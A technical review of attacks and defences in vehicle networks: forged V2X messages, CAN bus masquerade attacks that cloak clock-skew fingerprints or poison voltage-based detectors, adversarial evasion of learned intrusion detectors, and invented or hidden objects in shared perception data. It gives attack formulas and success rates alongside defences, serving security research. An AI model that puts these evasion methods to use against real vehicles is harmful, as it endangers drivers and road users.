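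In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 m/s, or about 166 km/h. The car behind it was barely moving, but its car-following application used the report to request a speed of 18 m/s. The car accelerated and hit the stationary one two seconds later at 6.57 m/s. A simple Class 2 check would have detected that the reported speed contradicted the stationary car's unchanging position, but it would not have detected the drifting position.

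False speed and motion reports had the largest effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without attacks. Only 17 of the 105 involved a vehicle that was under a speed command linked to an attacked message at the moment of impact, and even this link does not prove that the attack caused the collision. The other groups had between 60 and 76 collisions. If collisions were independent, a count of 66 would vary by about eight between runs by chance alone, so most of these differences are small enough to be random variation. The team ran one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so it cannot rule out chance.

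Collision counts can also miss a change in risk. When messages gave false vehicle dimensions, the number of collisions stayed at 66, but encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision rose from 794 to 861.

The simulation produced 66 collisions in an hour of traffic without attackers, which is far from realistic, probably because the team disabled the simulator's safe-speed check whenever an application controlled a car. Real cars with radar and automatic braking would override some of the commands, so the results describe vehicles that let radio messages fully control their speed. The team also switched off message security. This makes little difference when an insider sends a false speed, since the insider can sign the message anyway. But it makes attacks with invented vehicles easier, because each false identity would otherwise need a valid certificate.

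The effects of a false message can also spread through accurate ones. In the run that combined all the attacks, a stationary attacker reported an acceleration of 1.9 m/s². Vehicle A, which was not an attacker, responded by requesting a speed of 1.16 m/s and began to move. Its next message reported that movement correctly. Vehicle B received this message about a second after the attacker's false report, requested 2.79 m/s and also began to move from rest.

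A misbehaviour detector in B would have had no reason to flag A's message, which was true and agreed with any radar or witness. Revoking A's certificates would have punished a victim of the attack. Only a detector in A could have stopped the attack from affecting B, when the attacker's false acceleration data arrived.

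## Forged traffic inside the vehicle and intrusion detection on the CAN bus

When a car acts on a V2X radio message, it sends the command to accelerate or brake to the engine or brakes over the CAN bus. Even a false V2X message carries a signature that can be traced to a certificate, but classic CAN messages are unsigned, so an attacker who controls one control unit can send messages that appear to come from any other.

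### Messages without a sender

Bosch developed CAN in 1986. A message, called a frame, begins with an identifier, which is 11 bits long in the standard format. The identifier indicates what the message is about, such as engine speed, but not which unit sent it. It is followed by a length code, up to eight bytes of data (the payload) and a checksum for detecting transmission errors. Every unit receives every frame and uses the ones it needs.

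The identifier also sets a frame's priority. When two units start transmitting at the same time, each compares the bits it sends with the bits on the wire, where a 0 overrides a 1. If one identifier begins 0100 and the other 0110, the second unit sends a 1 at the third bit, reads a 0 and stops. The frame with the lower identifier is always sent first, so an attacker can block the bus by sending a stream of frames with very low identifiers.

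A payload usually contains several values, called signals. A receiver converts each signal's raw bits into a physical value using a scale and an offset. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) lists the conversions for one car. The car's engine temperature is 0.75 times the raw number minus 48, so a raw value of 184 means 90 °C. Manufacturers generally keep these conversions secret. The secrecy also makes detectors harder to design, according to *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025).

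Timing was the obvious feature to learn first, because it can be measured without decoding the payload. Most frames repeat at a fixed interval. If a unit sends its frame every 10 milliseconds, a detector should count 100 a second. An attacker who adds forged frames under the same identifier pushes the count above 100, since the real unit keeps transmitting. In 2015 Taylor, Japkowicz and Leblanc trained a classifier on such counts, the average interval between frames, and the number of bits that changed from one payload to the next.

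Attackers can avoid the extra frames by first silencing the real unit. Under CAN's error handling, a unit that keeps running into transmission errors takes itself off the network, and researchers have found ways to provoke those errors. In this masquerade attack, the attacker then sends forged frames at the silenced unit's normal rate, so the frame counts and intervals look right.

### Clock skew as a fingerprint

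Cho and Shin (2016), in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, found that the timing of frames can help identify the control unit that sent them. Each unit times its frames with its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. This difference in speed is called clock skew. Schneier on Security's *Detecting Spoofed Messages Using Clock Skew* (2016) noted that fingerprinting computers by their skew was not a new idea, but it suits the CAN bus because messages there don't name their sender.

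Suppose a unit sends a frame every T seconds by its own clock, and the nth frame after the first arrives a_n seconds after it by the receiver's clock. If both clocks ran at the same speed, a_n would equal n·T. The accumulated offset is the difference:

O_n = a_n − n·T

The offset grows in proportion to time, apart from a small error e_n caused by delays on the bus:

O_n = S · a_n + e_n

The slope S is the skew. With a skew of 100 parts per million and an interval of 10 milliseconds, each frame adds only one microsecond to the offset. Random delays easily hide such a small change, but after ten minutes the offset has reached 60 milliseconds.

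A patent application for the detector, also titled *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units For Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (2017), describes estimating S with recursive least squares, which updates the fitted line as new frames arrive. The detector keeps a running sum of the errors. If an attacker's unit with a skew of 150 parts per million takes over from the victim in the example, the offset departs from the fitted line by half a millisecond within ten seconds. Each error is small, but they all have the same sign, so the sum soon crosses the alarm threshold.

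These attacks require control of at least one unit on the bus, and a masquerade also requires a way to silence another. Cho and Shin tested the detector on a CAN prototype and on real vehicles, and it caught forged extra frames, suspended frames and masquerades.

The reply came from Sagong and colleagues in *Cloaking the Clock* (2017). An attacker cannot change the speed of a unit's clock, but the detector never measures the clock. It measures arrival times, and software on the attacker's unit decides when to transmit. If the attacker's unit has skew S_A and the victim's has skew S_B, the attacker only has to change the interval from T to approximately

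T′ = T · (1 + S_B − S_A)

With the skews from the example, that makes each interval half a microsecond shorter. The attack needs no more access than an ordinary masquerade, since every unit on the bus receives the victim's frames and can measure their skew beforehand. The attacker doesn't have to match the skew perfectly. Sagong and colleagues introduced the Maximum Slackness Index to measure how well the attack works when the match is inexact.

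A follow-up, *Shape of the Cloak* (2018), tested the attack on a prototype and on a real vehicle, the University of Washington's EcoCAR. The attack worked against Cho and Shin's type of detector and against a second version based on the Network Time Protocol, which computers use to synchronise their clocks. The researchers also derived the attack's probability of success from the properties of the attacker, the detector and the hardware. Their predictions differed from the measured success rates by an average of 3.0% for the first detector and 5.7% for the second. An attacker who knows these properties can therefore estimate in advance how likely an attack is to succeed.

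*ClockIDS* also uses clock skew, both to detect masquerades and to identify the unit that sent the forged frames. Any detector that infers skew from arrival times alone has the weakness that Sagong and colleagues exploited, although finer measurement forces the attacker to time the frames more precisely.

### Voltage fingerprints and poisoned retraining

Defenders next looked for a feature that the attacker's software could not set. A unit transmits a bit by changing the voltage on the two wires of the bus, and small differences between transmitters give each unit a slightly different voltage pattern. A voltage-based detector learns these patterns and uses them to check whether a frame with a given identifier comes from the right hardware. This fingerprint is stronger than clock skew because a single compromised unit cannot reshape its own signal at will.

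But voltages drift with temperature, battery charge and the age of the parts, so the detector has to relearn the patterns from time to time. Bhatia and colleagues showed in 2021 how an attacker could exploit this with two compromised units instead of one. When two units transmit at the same moment, the voltage on the bus combines both signals. In the first step, a poisoning attack, the compromised units use this effect to distort the victim's signal during retraining, and the detector learns the distorted pattern as the victim's. In the second step, an evasion attack, the two units transmit together to produce a similar pattern, and the detector attributes their forged frames to the victim. The team demonstrated both steps on the buses of real cars.

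The distortion works only if the attackers can synchronise their transmissions with the victim's. Bhatia and colleagues therefore proposed that each control unit change the format of its frames during retraining in a way the attackers cannot predict. The detector then learns from undistorted signals and can again detect a masquerade. Unlike VehiGAN's random choice of critics, this defence protects the training data and keeps the detector's output deterministic, but it requires changes to the control units' software, which a purely passive detector does not need.

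### Predicting the next payload

Fingerprinting cannot reveal that an attacker has taken over a unit if the unit still transmits under its own identifier. Detectors examine the payload to catch this case and to provide a second check on masquerades. A car cannot slow from 80 km/h to 20 km/h in ten milliseconds, and its reported engine speed, throttle and gear should agree with one another.

Some learned detectors predict the next payload from the previous ones. Let x_t be the signals in the current frame and f the prediction made from the 39 frames before it. The anomaly score is the distance between the two:

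s = ‖x_t − f(x_{t−39}, …, x_{t−1})‖

The detector raises an alarm if its anomaly score, s, exceeds a threshold set using normal traffic. Other detectors are autoencoders, which use the reconstruction error as the score.

Longari and colleagues attacked six such detectors. Four are predictors, two built from LSTMs and two from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a lighter kind of network with memory. The fifth, CANdito, is a larger autoencoder that reconstructs 40 frames at once. The sixth is a small autoencoder that examines one frame at a time, so it cannot detect a genuine payload that appears at the wrong moment.

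An attack on an image can change any pixel, but the bits in a CAN payload have different roles. The team first sorted them by how often they changed in normal traffic. Constant bits never change, counters rise by one with each frame, and checksums look random. The detectors receive only the remaining bits, which hold physical values and on-off flags, so the attack never has to use gradients to alter a counter or a checksum. On a real bus, the attacker would still have to set the counter to its next value and recompute the checksum from the altered payload, or the receiving unit might reject the frame. Neither step affects the detector's score, but recomputing the checksum requires its formula, which the manufacturer normally keeps secret.

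The attack starts from a harmful sequence of frames and changes it until the score falls below the threshold. The first method repeats the fast gradient sign step with a shrinking step size. The second moves along the gradient itself, so that the signals with the most influence on the score change most. The third adapts an image attack called DeepFool, which treats the score as a straight line near the current input and calculates how far away the threshold θ is:

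x′ = x − (1 + η) · (s − θ) · ∇s / ‖∇s‖²

The small factor η moves the input just past the threshold. For example, if the input is a single signal, the score is 0.5 too high and the slope is 2, the formula lowers the signal by slightly more than 0.25.

After each step, the program returns every signal to its permitted range and rounds it to a value that the available bits can represent. It leaves genuine frames in the window unchanged, because the attacker controls only the forged ones. Rounding makes the problem harder than it is for images. A flag is either 0 or 1, so a step of 0.3 has no effect. This is probably one reason the shrinking steps reduced detection by less than 8 percentage points on average, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

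### Results by detector and by the attacker's knowledge

The first dataset, ReCAN, contains more than two hours of traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia in the city and on the motorway. The researchers added five kinds of synthetic attack to frames with 12 identifiers. Some attacks replayed genuine payloads at the wrong time, some moved one signal gradually to a false value, and one filled the fields with random values. For the second dataset, researchers attacked a moving car through its diagnostic port and falsified the engine speed and the gear.

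White-box attackers had the detector. Grey-box attackers had its training data but not its design, so they trained a surrogate detector on that data. Black-box attackers trained a surrogate on their own recordings, which in practice might come from another car of the same model. Longari and colleagues simulated this second car by splitting each dataset in two, so both parts came from the same vehicle. A real second car, with a different driver, equipment and wear, might produce a less useful surrogate.

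The table gives each detector's recall, averaged over the seven kinds of attack. The column without evasion averages the published results for the individual attacks. The other columns also average over the three gradient methods, and the grey-box and black-box columns average over the surrogates as well.

| Detector | No evasion | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
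| CANdito | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Short LSTM | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long LSTM | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Short GRU | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long GRU | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

DeepFool was the most effective method. It reduced recall by an average of 31 percentage points in the white-box tests, and by 10 both when the attacker had the defender's training data and when the attacker had only similar traffic. Stealing the training data therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage over recording similar traffic. Having the model made a large difference, which matters because the industry installs the same control unit in a whole series of cars. Longari and colleagues add that knowing the detector's architecture did not noticeably help a black-box attacker, which was true of most attacks. But when the attack moved a signal gradually to its minimum, the best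 surrogates with the same architecture as the target reduced recall by about 35 to 42 points, roughly twice as much as on detectors of a different design.

CANdito appears to be the most robust detector, but the tests probably overstate its robustness. On four of the five ReCAN attacks, examples computed on a different model reduced CANdito's recall more than the best white-box examples, which were computed on CANdito itself. When the attack falsified the gear, the white-box search found no examples that evaded CANdito, yet examples transferred from the single-frame autoencoder cut its recall from 100% to 14%. (The paper's text says that no surrogate evaded CANdito on this dataset, but the results table shows this case.) An attacker with full knowledge can also use the transferred examples, so a white-box attack should reduce recall at least as much. When it doesn't, the usual explanation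 is that the gradient search got stuck and missed examples that a better search would find.

Even a detector with a perfect score before the attack could be evaded. All six detectors initially caught every frame with a falsified engine speed. DeepFool then got 85% of these frames past the single-frame autoencoder with changes so small that their average rounds to 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The signals in this dataset are nearly constant, so a detector can completely separate normal frames from falsified ones and still leave almost no margin between them.

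Some attacks often evaded detection without adversarial changes. When the attacker silenced a unit and replayed genuine payloads in its place, CANdito caught 36% of the attacks, the predictors between 21% and 27%, and the single-frame autoencoder almost none. The detectors also raised many false alarms on ReCAN. When an attack gradually changed a signal, only about 29–35% of the predictors' alarms were correct.

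In some grey-box tests, the changes seemed to make the attack easier to detect. For example, when the attack moved a signal gradually to its minimum, the predictors' recall was 10 to 17 points higher on frames with changes computed on CANdito. But the average size of some of those changes rounds to zero, and such small changes are unlikely to raise recall that much. A difference between the samples compared may explain part of the increase.

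### Forged frames that fit the traffic

A lower recall helps the attacker only if the altered frames still do harm. Longari and colleagues compared the altered signals with the original attack and with the signals the real unit would have sent. In several cases, the forged signal stayed close to normal traffic and still achieved the attack's aim. In others, the program failed to get some or all of the frames past the detector.

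In a third outcome, every frame passed the detector, but the changes that let it pass had also removed the attack. When an attack changes one signal and leaves the rest of the payload unchanged, the gradient tends to push that signal back to a value consistent with the others. In one example, the altered sequence scored low because it was nearly identical to the frames that the silenced unit would have sent. The published reductions in recall include such cases, so they overstate the danger, though the study did not measure by how much.

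Random payloads show the opposite problem. DeepFool did best against them, but against the predictors it typically changed the most affected field by 70–80% of its range. Because the original values were random, changing them did not hurt the attack, but the result is weak evidence about an attack meant to make a car brake.

A search of up to 50 steps also takes too long when the next frame is due within milliseconds. The team therefore computed evasive sequences in advance and looked for later moments in the recorded traffic when they would work again. Because the detectors are deterministic, a sequence that passed once will pass again if the frames before it are the same. For two of the 12 identifiers, whose signals changed slowly, there were many such moments. One sequence had almost 1,800 insertion points, and sequences preceded by a long run of matching frames succeeded 95% of the time.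 For the other ten, most sequences had few insertion points or none, and in more than 90% of the successes, no more than a couple of the preceding frames differed from the originals.

In a moving car, a forged frame also changes the frames that follow. If a false speed makes the transmission change gear, the engine speed changes and the next window of traffic no longer matches the one prepared for the attack. Recorded traffic cannot show this effect, and Longari and colleagues say their most important limitation is the lack of a test vehicle.

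### False alarms and missed attacks

In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested attacks that altered normal frames to cause false alarms and malicious frames to avoid detection. Their data came from ROAD, which contains more than three and a half hours of CAN traffic recorded from a real vehicle on a dynamometer, a test stand where the wheels turn while the car stays in place.

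Four of the five detectors use decision trees: a single tree, XGBoost, and random forest and extra trees, which both combine many randomised trees. The fifth is a small neural network. Each detector classifies a single frame from the values of its eight data bytes, without using its identifier or earlier frames. A byte pattern that is normal in one message may be an attack in another, and these detectors cannot distinguish the two cases.

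Without any adversarial changes, the neural network raised false alarms on 0.09% of normal frames and the tree-based detectors on about 0.2%. Those rates are low for most uses of machine learning but high for a CAN bus, because it carries so many frames. The Kia Soul recordings that Dang and colleagues used contain about 1,950 frames a second, so the neural network would raise about two false alarms a second and each tree-based detector about four.

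The attacker could change each byte by at most 1 or at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. Hossain and Moriano computed the changes on a neural network and reused them against the tree-based detectors. The false alarm rate on altered normal frames stayed below 2% for every detector and method. Earlier work by Aloraini and colleagues had found that such changes reliably caused false alarms in several models, so the evidence conflicts. Someone who can put frames on the bus can trigger alarms with a crude forgery, so they have little need to compute changes from gradients.

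Missed attacks rose much more. The table covers three forgeries and the strongest method, projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small gradient steps. The shares missed before alteration were measured on all malicious frames in the recordings, but the altered sets for the speedometer and reverse-lights-off forgeries were smaller, so small differences between columns mean little.

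| Forged signal | Detector | Missed before alteration | Bytes changed by up to 1 | Bytes changed by up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer at maximum | Random forest | 2.8% | 29.8% | 52.8% |
| Speedometer at maximum | Extra trees | 3.4% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| Speedometer at maximum | Neural network | 24.5% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Reverse lights on | Random forest | 1.7% | 39.3% | 92.7% |
| Reverse lights on | Extra trees | 1.8% | 14.6% | 50.3% |
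| Reverse lights on | Neural network | 11.0% | 20.7% | 45.5% |
| Reverse lights off | Random forest | 43.8% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Reverse lights off | Extra trees | 43.3% | 83.8% | 99.7% |
| Reverse lights off | Neural network | 63.1% | 72.4% | 85.6% |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees offer the best compromise and that gradient attacks can completely defeat the neural network. The second conclusion rests on a scenario with a forged engine temperature, in which the network missed all six altered frames. However, the network had already missed all 88 malicious frames in that scenario before anyone altered them. The study's attack success rate counts every altered frame that passes, including those that would have passed anyway. In the scenario that forges the reverse lights as off, for example, a one-step attack on random forest had a success rate of 44.8%, but the detector had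 missed 43.8% of the malicious frames without it.

The neural network often lost less performance than the trees, which is odd because the attacker had the network's gradients and attacked the trees only with examples made against the network. The results of the one-step method suggest a reason. For almost every detector, a budget of 5 produced exactly as many missed attacks as a budget of 1. This would happen if the gradient was zero for most frames, so that the step changed nothing. Projected gradient descent starts with a random change, so it would still alter the bytes. Part of its success against the trees may therefore come from random noise, which can change a tree's output when a byte lies close to a cut-off. The VehiGAN team compared its attacks with random noise of the same size, but Hossain and Moriano report no such comparison.

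They also don't claim that an altered frame still has its malicious effect. Changing a maximum speedometer signal by 5 probably preserves the effect. But a reverse light depends on particular bits, and adding 1 to a byte can flip the bit that switches it on.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

Longari and colleagues recommend adversarial training as a countermeasure, but they did not test it, and they warn that it could cause so many false alarms that a detector becomes unusable. They cite a 2021 experiment in which Li, Lin and Xiong attacked an LSTM detector on an in-vehicle Ethernet network. The attack reduced the detector's recall to as little as 2%, and retraining on adversarial examples restored it to about 98%.

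Dang and colleagues, who include two members of that team, reported similar success in 2025. They divided 20 signals from recordings of normal traffic in a Kia Soul into overlapping ten-second windows. In half of the windows, they replaced 11 of the signals for one second with random values from the normal range. An LSTM had to distinguish the altered windows from the unaltered ones. In the white-box tests, the team's own version of DeepFool evaded it in 99% of cases.

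The team retrained the detector after adding adversarial examples to the training data, leaving out those it already classified with high confidence. The retrained detector was 99.47% accurate on clean data and between 98.95% and 99.48% accurate against the four attacks tested. Dang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but the detector still misclassifies about one clean sample in 190. If that rate held on the road, a detector that examined a new window every second would make about 19 errors an hour.

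The task was also easier than detecting a real masquerade, because random values that last for a second and then vanish are inconsistent with the frames around them and the signals the attacker left alone. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds, so if windows from the same part of the drive are in both the training and test data, the test contains near copies of the training examples. The result is good evidence that retraining can restore a detector's performance against known gradient methods, but weak evidence about a replay of genuine payloads, which most of the detectors in Longari and colleagues' tests missed even without adversarial changes.

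### What regulators require and what newer buses change

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the permission to sell a vehicle model, in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles, support monitoring of threats and attacks, and keep data that allow investigators to analyse an attack. They must also report their monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation does not require machine learning, a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms. A manufacturer can meet it with fixed rules on message timing, a learned payload detector or another combination of measures.

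The alternative to better detection is to make forgery harder on the bus itself. CAN XL, the newest version of the standard, carries longer messages at higher speed and adds security features. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors still have every known weakness of the older versions. It also reports seven new flaws, which the researchers confirmed on commercial hardware in a test set-up that imitates a vehicle's network.

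An attacker who controls one computer on a CAN XL network could use these flaws to intercept and replace messages or take another computer offline. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. The attacker could also send different versions of a message to different systems. An intrusion detection system that listens at only one point might then examine a harmless version while the brakes receive another.

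The flaws do not help an outsider get into the network. Miller and Valasek had to get in first when they attacked a Jeep Cherokee remotely in 2015. Car thieves who inject messages through exposed wiring need neither a remote break-in nor an attack on a learned model. Few production vehicles use CAN XL, so there is still time to change the standard. One manufacturer of the tested devices has released a fix.

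The Georgia Tech team proposes changes to the protocol and recommends message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity. Authentication would prevent a compromised unit from sending frames in another unit's name, the attack that the clock and voltage fingerprints were meant to detect. The unit could still send false values under its own identifier with valid authentication, just as an insider can sign a false safety message. Only a check of the payload could reveal that attack.

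## Invented and hidden objects in shared sensor data

A car can use its radar to detect a false speed or position in a safety message if the sender is in view. In collaborative (or cooperative) perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can learn about road users it cannot see, such as a cyclist behind a parked bus. If the only vehicle that can see the cyclist leaves the cyclist out of its shared data, the receiver has no measurement of its own to reveal the omission.

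### Points, features and object lists

Vehicles can share data at different stages of processing. In early fusion, they exchange raw LiDAR points, and the receiver runs its detector on all the points together. This keeps the most information but takes a lot of bandwidth. In late fusion, each vehicle runs its own detector and sends a list of objects, each with a box giving its position and size. The collective perception message is an example of such a list.

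Intermediate fusion divides one neural network between the vehicles. The sender runs the first layers on its LiDAR scan and transmits the resulting feature map, a grid of the road seen from above with many numbers in each cell. The receiver merges the maps, for example by averaging them cell by cell, and its remaining layers turn the merged map into boxes. Most researchers study this method because feature maps need less bandwidth than points and preserve more detail than boxes.

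A malicious member can sign false data in any of these schemes, as with safety messages. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compares what such a member can do. With object lists, the attacker only has to add a box or leave one out. Leaving one out achieves little if an honest car reports the same object, because the receiver keeps that car's box.

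False raw points must be consistent with how the sensor works. Each laser ray normally returns one point, and a solid object hides whatever is behind it. To invent a car, the attacker places a 3D model at the chosen spot, traces the rays of its own LiDAR, and replaces the original points with points on the model's surface. Hiding a real car is harder because honest vehicles still send points from it. The attacker covers the car with points from a slightly larger shape, designed in advance so that the detector does not recognise it as a vehicle.

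Altered features are the hardest to inspect, because no law of physics determines what number a cell should contain and a person cannot read the map. Zhang and colleagues only had to keep the altered values within the range found in normal traffic. Even a map from an honest vehicle contains values that the receiver cannot predict, because the sender sees the scene from a different position. *CP-Guard+* (2025) reports that the features of malicious and honest vehicles have highly similar distributions, which makes it difficult to train a model to separate them.

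### The first attacks on shared features

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, were the first to attack this form of sharing. If F stands for the layers in the sending car and G for the merging and final layers, car i sends m_i = F(x_i) and the receiver computes:

Z = G(m_1, …, m_i + δ, …, m_N)

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ to make the boxes in Z as wrong as possible without changing any feature value by more than 0.1. The team tested this attack on real LiDAR recordings, from which a simulator computed what other vehicles in the scene would have seen. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

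With one malicious car in a group of two, precision fell from 82.2 to 7.6. The drop was smaller in larger groups, from 89.9 to 52.3 with four cars and from 92.9 to 76.2 with six, because merging more maps from honest cars reduces the malicious one's influence. Random noise of the same size as the malicious changes had no effect. When three attackers in a group of six coordinated their changes, precision fell to 35.1.

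The attack was much less effective when the attacker lacked the receiver's model. Two networks trained for the same task can arrange their features quite differently, so changes computed on an ordinary surrogate model lowered precision only from 82.2 to 81.3. When Tu and colleagues trained the surrogate to imitate intercepted feature maps, precision fell to 72.5. Keeping the model secret gives little protection where all members use the same network, since a malicious member already has a copy.

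Adversarial training worked well against the known attack. With four cars and one attacker, it raised precision under attack from 52.3 to 90.0 without lowering precision when there was no attack. But precision fell to 75.3 when three attackers targeted a model trained against only one.

### Ghost cars at chosen places

Tu's attack is designed to cause as many errors as possible, wherever they occur. Zhang and colleagues reproduced it and found that it added an average of 56 false boxes to each scan, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. The attack also requires the other cars' data from the same instant, but in practice those data arrive too late.

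Zhang and colleagues aimed to invent or hide one object at a chosen place in real time. Their attacker computes a change from the previous LiDAR scan and shifts it to where the target will be in the next one, which leaves a full scan cycle of about 100 milliseconds for the computation. The attack on features starts from faked points, takes one gradient step per scan, and changes only a 5-by-5-metre square. The team ran 300 simulated scenarios for inventing objects and 300 for hiding them, each with three to five connected cars and the target less than 30 metres from the victim.

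| Shared data | Success in inventing an object | Success in hiding an object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attempt to invent an object succeeded if a detected box overlapped the target area at all, and an attempt to hide one succeeded if no box did. The first criterion is generous, though the invented boxes were fairly well placed on average.

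The researchers also drove three LiDAR-equipped cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and recorded eight scenarios. They applied the attacks to the recordings and ran the driving software Baidu Apollo on the result. In one scenario, the victim was turning right at a green light. A false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames when the cars shared LiDAR points, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attacker hid a vehicle approaching from behind while the victim pulled out of a parking space. Apollo reported a collision, but no cars collided on the track.

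Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), has every car share a second, simpler map that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver merges these maps and checks the detected boxes against them. A box in a free area suggests an invented object, and an occupied area without a box suggests a hidden one. The paper's abstract reports that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with 3% false positives, but its results table lists detection rates of 81–84% for the individual attacks. On the Mcity recordings, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

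One honest car that sees the target area is enough for CAD to detect a contradiction, even if the attacker also falsifies its own map. Identifying the attacker is harder, because the receiver can take a majority vote but attackers will win it if they outnumber the honest cars. If only attackers can see the area, CAD has no contradiction to detect. In the simulated scenarios, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but these scenarios had several cooperating cars nearby.

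CAD's maps can also help the attacker. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that the maps show a malicious member what the group can collectively see, and therefore where and when no other member's data will contradict false data.

### Consensus by repeated draws

Adversarial training depends on knowing the attack. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a detector against projected gradient descent. Its precision was 75.6 under that attack but 43.2 under a different gradient attack. Their defence, ROBOSAC, does not require knowledge of how the attacker computes the change to the shared data. It assumes that honest partners will add to what a car sees without contradicting much of it.

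The receiver first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks a random subset of partners, merges their features with its own, detects objects again, and compares the two sets of boxes. If they agree closely enough, it uses the merged result. Otherwise it picks another random subset, and if it runs out of attempts, it uses its own detections.

Suppose 20% of partners are attackers and the receiver wants three partners. If each choice is independent, a draw contains no attacker with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. All of N draws fail with probability (1 − 0.512)^N. Six draws leave a 1.35% chance of failure and seven leave 0.66%, so seven are needed for 99% confidence. The general formula, for a share of attackers η, s partners per draw and a required confidence p, is:

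N = ⌈ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In the experiments the choices were not independent, because the receiver had only five partners, one of them malicious. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the attacker, so each draw has a 0.4 probability of being clean, and seven draws give 97.2% confidence of finding a clean group. The measured success rates of 45% with one draw and 77% with three are closer to this calculation (40% and 78%) than to the independent one (51% and 88%). A receiver that never repeated a group would be certain to find a clean one by the seventh draw, since only six groups contain the attacker. Drawing at random saves computation on average, but the defence works even if the attacker can predict the draws.

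Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on simulated traffic at a crossroads. Precision was 39.7 with no defence and 63.5 when the receiver used only its own sensors, so sharing data without a defence was worse than not sharing. With up to seven draws, ROBOSAC raised precision to 77.3, close to the 78.0 reached with three honest partners.

Each draw takes 27 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, and processing the receiver's own view takes another 17. The test data had five scans a second, which leaves time for about seven draws per scan. Ten scans a second, a common rate for LiDAR, would leave time for three. If the same partners stay nearby, the receiver can store which ones it rejected and skip most of this work.

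ROBOSAC compares results with the receiver's own view, so a majority of attackers cannot simply outvote it, but they do make groups without attackers rare. With 60% attackers, the formula requires 70 draws for groups of three partners, which takes nearly two seconds of computation per scan. If exactly three of five partners are malicious, every group of three includes an attacker. The receiver could test all five in turn to find a single honest partner. Without one, it would have to rely on its own sensors.

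However much computation it uses, the comparison cannot reliably distinguish invented objects from real ones that only partners can see. Suppose the receiver sees eight objects and honest partners reveal four more behind a lorry. A check strict enough to reject one invented car would also reject these partners. Loosening it to accept their four objects would let an attacker add four invented ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes attacks have a large effect on the output and that subtler attacks might pass, though in 2023 they knew of none.

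### Attacks that pass the consensus check

Two years later, *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presented such an attack. The attacker preserves agreement about objects that the receiver detects with confidence. Elsewhere it reverses what an honest partner would do, weakening real objects that the receiver detects only faintly, strengthening faint false detections, and hiding objects that the receiver cannot see. It also invents objects, preferably close to itself and far from the receiver, where an honest partner would probably add something.

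The supplement to *Pretend Benign* reports results on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles. Without a defence, the paper's attack reduced average precision from 0.68 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a loose match between detected and true boxes as correct. Three older attacks reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.55, and none ever got past ROBOSAC or a second defence that compares features. With either defence, precision under the older attacks was 0.60, presumably because the receiver had rejected its partner and was using only its own view. The defences thus prevented the damage from the older attacks but lost the improvement from 0.60 to 0.68 that sharing had brought.

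The 2025 attack required the victim's model, but Lin, Huang and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2026 sequel, *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. They computed changes that worked across several surrogate models and stored the recurring patterns in a dictionary. During the attack, a small network predicts where to apply these patterns, which takes less than 56 milliseconds per message. In some tests, both defences accepted close to 100% of the malicious messages. This acceptance rate does not measure how much harm the messages did. The attacker also still has to send features in a format compatible with the victim's network.

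In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) doubt that errors in blind spots matter much. In a typical example of Pretend Benign, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. But distance alone is a poor guide to danger at a junction. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, and the ghost that stopped Apollo during its right turn was in the victim's blind spot.

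The PosePert attack targets cars that the victim can see. It shifts a real car's detected position by up to half a metre per frame, so the false bounding box still overlaps most of the true one. The CAD defence does not flag such a small conflict. A defence that compares whole feature maps also detects little difference, because the attack changes about 50 of some 140,000 grid cells. But after several frames, the victim's tracking software wrongly registers the neighbouring car as moving into the victim's lane.

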